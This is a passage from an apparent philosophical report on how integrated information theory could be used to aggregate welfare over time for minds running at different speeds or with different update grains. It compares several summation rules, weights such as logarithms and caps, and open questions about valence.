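Suppose a pain has a badness of 5 and lasts ten seconds. For a mind running at normal speed, T′ = 1 and the total is 50. For a mind running 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000), ten seconds of the same pain total 50,000. If the fast mind goes through only what the slow mind goes through in ten seconds, it takes a hundredth of a second, and the total is 5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 50.

Kalish supports this by pointing to how we measure other things that brains do. If a brain runs faster and processes a given amount of a hormone in half the time, we don't say that it processed half as much. Pain may be different, though, because we can count a hormone's molecules however fast the brain runs, but it is unclear what the corresponding units of a steady pain would be.

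The formula also depends on which process makes up the person. Kalish chooses a part of thought, because its speed determines how fast the world seems to move. In discussion, Mogensen suggested that we could equally identify with our feelings, and a steady feeling has no obvious speed. Kalish takes this seriously and regards the proposal as incomplete. The proposal is a clear statement of what a supporter of felt duration should believe, but someone who measures pain by the clock will reject the step that introduces T′.

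### What integrated information theory adds

IIT bears on several steps in this dispute. The inferences below are original to this report.

Barrett and colleagues interpret IIT as implying that experiences fill time without gaps. If so, y = 0 in Mogensen's formula and the limit is 1 + 0/x = 1. Pain would already fill all the time from its beginning to its end, so packing the frames more densely couldn't add any. This would rule out the only explanation Mogensen found for how more frames could make even a steady pain worse. It would also rule out St. Jules's instantaneous frames, which need gaps between them.

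On the other hand, IIT weakens Mogensen's objection from continuous minds. IIT's proponents assume that every physical system updates in discrete steps. If they are right, no mind is continuous, and every mind updates a finite number of times in a minute of pain.

This gives the frame theory only limited help, because no established physical theory includes such steps. Mogensen could also restate his objection. If physicists discovered that time is continuous, eight hours of pain would still be worse than one second of it, so the reason longer pains are worse can't depend on time being discrete.

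Discrete steps also affect the example of the one-second and two-second pains. If each step lasts a picosecond, the shorter pain has a trillion steps and the longer one two trillion, so the steps can't be paired one to one. The two pains are then no longer indistinguishable in Mogensen's sense, so they aren't a counterexample to the principle that indistinguishable experiences have equal value. But Simone's runs also have different numbers of steps, so they are no longer indistinguishable either, and the principle no longer implies that they are equally good.

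Pairing up windows the length of the update grain, instead of ticks, changes the result. At a grain of 30 milliseconds, the one-second pain has about 33 windows and the two-second pain about 67. A fast mind and a slow one go through the same states in the same number of windows.

If felt duration is measured in windows, the two-second pain is worse than the one-second pain and a life has the same value at any speed, which are the two results supporters of felt duration want. The update grain is also a unit of time that belongs to the mind itself and applies to bees as well as people, which the speed-of-thought theory lacked. However, IIT's texts don't settle whether an unchanged pain in the next window is a new experience. Mogensen's challenge also applies to windows as much as to frames, because supporters still have to explain why dividing a steady pain into more windows would make it worse.

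IIT also has its own account of felt duration, in which a moment's length is the number of instants it includes. This account treats felt duration as part of the experience itself, but it applies only to a single extended present, so it doesn't seem to be the theory Mogensen challenges his opponents to find. One can't get the length of a long pain by adding up presents, because each overlaps heavily with the one before. With seven instants in each present and a new present every 30 milliseconds, a second contains 33 presents, and adding them up gives 33 × 7 = 231 instants, most of them repeats.

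Timeless experiences are an even clearer problem for measuring pain by felt duration. If a painful experience can be timeless too, this measure would give it no weight, however intense it was.

Under IIT, a fast mind and its slow counterpart have the same cause-effect structure. If the value of an experience depends only on what it is like, and IIT is right that the structure determines this completely, then each of the fast mind's experiences is exactly as bad as the matching one in the slow mind. To conclude that the two lives have equal value, as on the felt-duration view, one must also add up their experiences without regard to how long each lasts by the clock. Someone who measures by the clock can accept that the matching structures are equally bad and still hold that it is worse for one to exist for 30 milliseconds than for the other to exist for 30 microseconds. IIT can't settle this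 disagreement, because the structure includes neither clock time nor the number of windows.

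## Ways to add up integrated information over a life

Comparing whole lives requires a formula as well as a view about clock time and felt duration. IIT's proponents don't offer one, and there seems to be no published proposal for weighting welfare by Φ over time. The four rules below are original to this report, although some resemble published ideas.

### Four rules

Let Φ(t) be the Φ of a mind's complex at clock time t. Let L be the length of the mind's life and T its update grain, both in seconds.

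The **clock total** is the integral of Φ over clock time:

∫ Φ(t) dt

The **macro-state total** adds up the Φ of successive macro states, taken back to back so that none overlap. There are N = L / T of them:

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_N

The **change total** has one term for the mind's first state and one for each change of state after that, however long each state lasts. If there are M changes, it is

Φ₀ + Φ₁ + … + Φ_M

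**Mean Φ** has no term for duration, because dividing by L removes it:

(1/L) ∫ Φ(t) dt

Suppose a mind with a grain of 30 milliseconds passes through three states with Φ values of 90, 100 and 110. In one version each state lasts 30 milliseconds, and in the other the third lasts 60 milliseconds.

| Rule | Each state lasts 30 ms | Last state lasts 60 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Clock total | 9 ibit-seconds | 12.3 ibit-seconds |
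| Macro-state total | 300 ibits | 410 ibits |
| Change total | 300 ibits | 300 ibits |
| Mean Φ | 100 ibits | 102.5 ibits |

The macro-state total is close to an idea in Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*, which holds that an animal's rate of experience determines how many subjective moments of pain a painful event produces. Weighting each moment by Φ gives the macro-state total. Kalish's formula gives the same total, ∫ Φ(t) × (1/T) dt, if Φ replaces the badness of the pain and the speed of the mental process is the number of macro states per second, 1/T.

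### Three lives

Suppose that Φ is constant, that the grain at normal speed is 30 milliseconds, and that running faster doesn't change the Φ of each state. Eighty years is about 2.52 billion seconds, or 84 billion macro states at normal speed. A mind running at k = 1,000 goes through the same states in 29 days, and through 84 trillion states if it lives for 80 years.

The table gives totals relative to the normal life. It assumes that each mind enters a new state once per macro state.

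| | 80 years at normal speed | The same states in 29 days | 80 years at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro states | 84 billion | 84 billion | 84 trillion |
| Clock total | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Macro-state total | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Change total | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Mean Φ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clock total suits someone who measures pain by the clock, and the macro-state total suits someone who measures it by felt duration.

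Mean Φ can't be the value of a life, because it makes a one-minute life as good as an 80-year life with the same mean. It can also make extra years count as a loss. If someone lives for 80 years with a Φ of 100 and then ten more with a Φ of 60, the last ten lower the mean to 95.6. The mean also depends on which periods one includes. The mind on a shared chip that runs for one millisecond in every second has a mean of 100 over the time it is running, but 0.1 over the whole period.

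The result of averaging the clock total and the macro-state total depends on how each is scaled. Suppose someone thinks each rule is equally likely to be right. If they set the normal life to 1 under both rules, the long fast life averages (1 + 1,000) / 2 = 500.5, about 500 times as much as the normal life. If they set the long fast life to 1 instead, the normal life averages (1 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.5005, so the fast life is worth only about twice as much. Avoiding this would require an exchange rate between ibit-seconds and ibits, and IIT doesn't include one.

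### Mean Φ as a measure of intensity

Barrett and colleagues propose taking the mean of Φ for a different purpose. They want to describe global states of consciousness, such as dreamless sleep, ordinary wakefulness and anaesthesia. A single value of Φ describes only one moment, so they suggest sampling many moments and calculating several quantities:

- the mean of Φ, as a measure of how intense consciousness is on average;
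- the variance over time of quantities in the cause-effect structure, as a measure of how much the contents of consciousness change;
- the complexity of the structure's geometry and topology, as a measure of how complex the experience is.

They offer this set because they think it is a mistake to equate a high Φ with more consciousness. They acknowledge that IIT officially treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness, but think it is unclear which feature of experience Φ captures. If they are right, a higher total under any of the four rules doesn't necessarily mean that the mind experienced more.

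None of their measures changes under a uniform speed-up if one calculates it over the same sequence of states, but some can change if one calculates them over the same length of clock time. Suppose a quantity in the structure switches between 0 and 10 every minute. In most one-second samples it doesn't change, so its variance is zero. In a mind 1,000 times faster, it switches every 60 milliseconds, and its variance within a second is about 25. The fast mind's experience then looks far more varied, although over an hour the variance is 25 in both minds.

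A practical obstacle to using any of these formulas is that researchers can't calculate Φ for a brain. They use other measures instead, such as the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues describe these as proxies for Φ, not approximations of it. An approximation has a limit on its error, and these measures have no such limit. They compare this to judging a country's standard of living by its gross domestic product, which is informative even though no formula connects the two. In simple models, different proxies for Φ often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same parameter. Adding up a proxy over a lifetime therefore wouldn't give even a rough total of Φ.

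### A mind that never changes

Imagine a mind that stays in one state for 80 years, with the same Φ as the minds above. The 2025 revision of φs makes this practically impossible, but it is still a useful test of the rules. The totals are again relative to the active life at normal speed:

| | Idle at normal speed | Idle at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock total | 1 | 1 |
| Macro-state total | 1 | 1,000 |
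| Change total | 1/84 billion | 1/84 billion |
| Mean Φ | 1 | 1 |

The change total fails this test. It counts 80 years in a single state of agony as no more than 30 milliseconds of it, so torture would count as almost harmless if the torturer held the victim in one state.

Another fault of the change total is that it can count an active mind's size twice. If one complex has twice as many units as another and the units in both switch equally often, the larger complex changes state about twice as often. Its Φ will often be higher as well.

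The macro-state total counts the agony in full, but it also counts the fast idle mind's agony as a thousand times worse than the slow one's, although nothing happens in either mind. The clock total counts the two as equally bad, which seems the best answer here.

A mixed rule could count macro states while a mind is active and clock time while it is idle. But this rule would need the missing exchange rate between ibits and ibit-seconds. It would also need a definition of "idle", because a mind can be hardly active without being completely still, for example if one unit out of a billion switches every hour.

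An idle grid has a high mean Φ by the measures of Barrett and colleagues, but no variance and minimal complexity. The lack of variance and complexity reflects how little is in the experience, but it would be a poor guide to welfare, because steady agony also has no variance.

### Two minds with different grains

Speed isn't the only thing that affects a mind's grain. In the earlier relay example, A and B affected each other through relays. The pair's φs was highest at a grain of two updates, over which a signal arrived correctly 82% of the time. Suppose an engineer removes the relays and connects A and B directly, with connections that are also 82% reliable. The pair's transition probability matrix at a grain of one update is then the same as the old pair's at two. If each pair were a complex and an update lasted a millisecond, the results would be:

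| | With relays | Connected directly |
|---|---|---|
| Update grain | 2 ms | 1 ms |
| φs | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Φ | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Clock total per second | 2.34 ibit-seconds | 2.34 ibit-seconds |
| Macro-state total per second | 1,170 ibits | 2,340 ibits |

No component runs faster, but the macro-state total doubles. A supporter of felt duration can accept this because the cause-effect structure doesn't include whatever lies between the units. Under IIT, the change is therefore equivalent to running the pair twice as fast.

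The result is harder to accept for two minds that think at the same pace. Suppose one has a grain of 30 milliseconds and the other a grain of 15, because their units are organized differently. Both have a Φ of 100, take equally long to finish a thought, and follow a conversation equally well. The mind with the finer grain has 67 macro states per second instead of 33, so its pains count twice as much under the macro-state total. But they aren't more intense, and nothing in this mind happens any faster. The clock total and mean Φ are the same for both minds. The finer grain would probably bring more changes of state, which would raise the change total.

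The macro-state total also depends on the length of the shortest experienced interval, which nobody knows. Comolatti and colleagues cite thresholds from 10 to 60 milliseconds, so an eighty-year human life could contain between 42 billion and 252 billion macro states. This uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons between people who all have the same grain, but it could change a comparison between a person and a chip by a factor of six. If the units of one complex have different grains, as IIT's formal definition allows, L / T has no single value.

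The clock total does best on these two tests. But a supporter of felt duration will still ask why the life that took 29 days should be worth a thousandth as much as the same life lived slowly.

### Why Φ is not yet welfare

Φ is never negative, so all four rules would rank a life of agony as highly as a life of joy with the same Φ. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee distinguishes welfare goods, welfare subjects and welfare levels. Under IIT, Φ could help identify welfare subjects, but a subject's welfare level also depends on how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are.

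IIT doesn't yet explain valence. Tononi and Boly treat pain as an accidental feature of experience, one that some experiences have and others don't, and they think people can have experiences without any emotional tone. Such an experience could have a very high Φ and no valence. Barrett and colleagues count the capacity for suffering among the important features of consciousness that IIT has not yet addressed, and they doubt that measures derived from the cause-effect structure will capture all such features.

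The most developed attempt to fill this gap comes from outside the group that created IIT. Johnson (2016), in *Principia Qualia*, assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object like the one IIT aims to produce, and proposes that the object's symmetry determines how pleasant the experience is. He reaches this proposal partly by elimination, arguing that valence is probably a simple property of the whole experience and so should correspond to a simple property of the whole object. He also draws on the pleasantness of consonant music, which even two-month-old infants seem to prefer to dissonant music.

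Johnson treats valence as separate from the amount of consciousness. He predicts that pleasant brain states should be easier to compress than unpleasant ones, once researchers control for the degree of consciousness. He also predicts that weak magnetic stimulation of the thalamus should feel better at frequencies such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz than at slightly mistuned ones such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. He places happiness and suffering in a space with dimensions for valence, intensity and consciousness. This is the closest published proposal to the formulas below, but it includes no rule for adding up over time.

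The hypothesis is very speculative, and Johnson says the data for a direct test are a long way off. One reader objected that symmetry might often trigger pleasure without being pleasure. The hypothesis also makes the problem of idle grids worse. A uniform grid presumably has a very symmetrical structure, so it would be blissful as well as conscious, and a larger grid would have more bliss.

Even with a good theory of valence, one would have to decide what to do with Φ. Let v(t) be the intensity of an experience, positive if it is pleasant and negative if it is unpleasant. One option is to use Φ only to establish that the subject is conscious, and then to add up v:

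∫ v(t) dt

Another is to multiply v by Φ:

∫ Φ(t) v(t) dt

Suppose two minds have an hour-long headache with v = −3, and that one has a Φ of 100 and the other 1,000. The first formula gives −3 for each of them. The second gives −300 and −3,000. (These formulas use clock time. For felt duration, one would divide by T inside the integral.)

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as an open question whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness, and whether that would change how bad they are. A headache seems to matter less when one is half asleep, which is a reason to multiply v by Φ. But the headache probably also feels less intense then, so v already reflects the difference and multiplying by Φ would count it twice.

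Another problem with multiplying is that Φ measures the whole experience, not just the pain. According to IIT, much of the richness of ordinary experience comes from visual space, so someone who lost part of their visual cortex would presumably have a lower Φ. Multiplying would then make their toothache count for less than before, even if it hurt just as much.

One could instead multiply v by the integrated information of the pain alone. This fits IIT in principle, since Tononi and Boly hold that each content of an experience corresponds to a substructure of the cause-effect structure. But IIT's proponents haven't worked out which substructure corresponds to pain. Relations also bind the pain to everything else in the experience, and it isn't obvious which of these relations to count as part of the pain.

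Φ cannot be used as a measure of intensity either. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) hypothesise that human pleasures and pains cover an enormous range, with extremes far beyond ordinary experience. If a waking person's Φ varies much less than that, a sum of Φ would miss most of the difference between a mild headache and the worst pain a person can have.

The philosopher David Chalmers would object to both formulas because they give no value to a conscious life without pleasure or pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he argues that only conscious beings have moral status, but that they don't need to be capable of pleasure or suffering to have it. Someone who agrees could add a separate term for the value of experience without valence, and might use Φ to measure the richness of that experience. However, having moral status doesn't determine how much a being's experiences are worth, so Chalmers's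 view doesn't imply that this term should grow in proportion to Φ.

### Counting speed twice

A mind's speed can enter a calculation through the number of experiences, their felt duration, the weight given to the subject, or the intensity of the pain, so it is easy to count speed more than once.

In the earlier example of Kalish's formula, ten seconds of a pain with a badness of 5 came to 50,000 for a mind running at k = 1,000. That total already includes the fast mind's extra experiences, since they are what make up its extra felt time. Multiplying by another 1,000 because the fast mind has 1,000 times as many experiences per second would count them twice and wrongly give 50 million.

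The same mistake is harder to notice inside a moral weight. An analyst might give a fast animal a higher weight because it can fit more welfare into a year, and then measure its welfare in subjective years, which counts the extra time twice. The mistake can also go unnoticed in pain ratings. If patients rate an episode as terrible partly because it seemed to go on forever, multiplying the rating by felt duration counts that duration again.

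Measures of rate cause a similar problem. Dividing Φ by the grain gives ibits per second, and integrating that rate over clock time gives the macro-state total. But adding up the rate over macro states counts the grain twice. With a Φ of 100, each macro state of the normal life contributes 100 / 0.03, or about 3,300 ibits per second. In the compressed life, which takes 29 days, each macro state contributes 3.3 million. Both lives have the same number of macro states, so the compressed life's total is 1,000 times higher.

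That life is a convenient check on any formula. Its total should be 0.001 times the original's if the formula uses clock time, and equal to the original's if it uses felt duration. If the total is 1,000 times the original's, the formula has probably counted speed twice.

The word "intensity" can lead to a related error, because Barrett and colleagues use it for mean Φ, whereas the intensity of a pain is how much it hurts. Anyone who multiplies mean Φ by how much a pain hurts needs a reason to think the two are independent.

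### When one more unit outweighs a million-fold speed-up

Speed multiplies the macro-state total by k. Adding units to a complex could have a far larger effect. A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, each of which could have a distinction, and any set of distinctions could form a relation if their causes or effects overlap. The maximum number of relations is therefore 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1, as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) point out in *Upper bounds for integrated information*. They also prove that the distinctions' total integrated information can't exceed (n²/2) × 2ⁿ.

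| Units | Possible distinctions | Upper bound on the distinctions' total | Possible relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 36 ibits | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 128 ibits | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | 400 ibits | 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | 1,152 ibits | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | 127 | 3,136 ibits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Going from five units to six multiplies the number of possible relations by about 4.3 billion, more than 4,000 times the effect of a million-fold speed-up. Going from six to seven multiplies it by 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far more than the 30-billion-fold speed-up that would shrink a 30-millisecond grain to one picosecond.

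These are numbers of possible relations, though, and Φ adds up their integrated information. Many relations could be extremely weak, since none can have more integrated information than the weakest distinction in it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also derive an upper bound on the relations' total, which is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ ibits for five units and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for six, about six billion times as much. So the upper bound on Φ grows about as fast as the number of relations.

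But no real system could come close to this bound. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that the distinctions of a system with more than one unit can't all have their maximum integrated information. If a set of units reaches its maximum, no larger set containing it and no smaller set within it can reach its own maximum over any of the same units. This is because integrated information measures what a whole adds to its parts, and the whole adds nothing if the parts already determine the outcome.

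The six-unit lattice from the first section has a Φ of 6,747, and the bound for six units is about 50 million billion times higher.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also designed systems that show this explosive growth. In these systems, every set of a given size fixes its own next state with certainty, and the relations' total comes very close to a lower, more realistic bound that still grows roughly as 2^(2ⁿ). Systems with random transition probabilities had lower totals. Regular, grid-like systems have many subsets with the same pattern of connections, so they are generally more likely to reach high values than randomly connected ones.

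There are several reasons not to apply this growth to real minds. Each designed system is optimal in only one of its states, and how to build one that does well in many is an open question. The designs are also fully deterministic, so under the 2025 revision none of them would be a complex, and none would have a Φ value. A little noise could make φs positive again, but the published bounds don't establish how much Φ would remain. Adding a unit also doesn't always help, because the new unit may not become part of the complex, as in the three-unit network from the first section.

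Given the bounds, size could easily outweigh speed in a suitably organized system, but a larger brain or chip may not actually have a higher Φ than a smaller one.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi nevertheless conjecture that the densely connected lattice at the back of the human cortex has a "hyper-astronomical" Φ. Suppose that they are right and that Φ in such lattices grows at anything like the maximum rate. If welfare were proportional to Φ, a person with one more unit in their complex than anyone else would matter more than the rest of humanity combined, whatever speed anyone ran at. We would also have reason to sacrifice people for the large, simple circuits in Aaronson's objection, at least if the circuits could feel pleasure.

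### Logarithms and caps

One way to avoid this is to weight experiences by a quantity that grows more slowly than Φ, such as its logarithm:

log₂(1 + Φ)

Adding 1 keeps the weight from becoming negative when Φ is below 1 ibit. With a negative weight, the pains of very simple minds would count as benefits.

If Φ grew as fast as the number of possible relations, taking the logarithm once wouldn't be enough. Five units would have a weight of about 31 and six units about 63, so each extra unit would still double the weight. Taking the logarithm again would reduce the weights to about 5 and 6, but that is roughly the number of units, which can be counted without calculating Φ.

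The logarithm also changes the balance between size and speed. Compare a mind with a Φ of one million at normal speed to a mind with a Φ of 100 at k = 1,000. In the time the first mind has one macro state, the second has 1,000:

| Weight of each macro state | Large slow mind | Small fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| log₂(1 + Φ) | 19.9 | 6,660 |

The large mind's total is ten times higher than the small mind's with the original weight, but the small mind's total is more than 300 times higher than the large mind's with the logarithm. Taking the logarithm after adding up the macro states, instead of before, would also shrink the effect of speed, but it would shrink the value of a long life too. If a life's total before taking the logarithm is high, doubling the life's length would add only about one unit to the logarithm, whether the life had lasted a day or a century.

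Another drawback is that many small minds can easily outweigh a large one. A mind with a Φ of 1,023 has a weight of 10. Two separate minds with a Φ of 31 each have a combined weight of 10 as well, 5 from each, although their combined Φ is only 62. Some people will welcome this because it gives more importance to the number of subjects. But it also means that splitting a mind in two could raise the total even if the split destroyed nearly all of the integrated information.

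A cap is simpler. One counts Φ up to some limit, C, and ignores anything above it:

min(Φ, C)

With a cap, no single mind can dominate because of its size. The drawback is that differences above the cap don't matter, which is hard to justify if Φ is the quantity of consciousness. A cap also leaves the steep growth below it unchanged. Suppose that C is 10¹⁸ ibits and that Φ equals the number of possible relations. A complex of six units reaches the cap, while a complex of five has about two billionths of its weight. In practice, the cap works as a threshold, and almost every mind counts either fully or hardly at all.

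Barrett and colleagues suggest another kind of threshold. People who dislike IIT's panpsychism could reserve the word "consciousness" for structures above a certain level of complexity and call everything below it "proto-consciousness". They think this might ease worries about giving moral rights to too many things. If only structures above the threshold counted towards total welfare, trillions of tiny, very fast complexes in ordinary electronics could not outweigh people through numbers and speed alone. However, IIT provides no basis for choosing the level.
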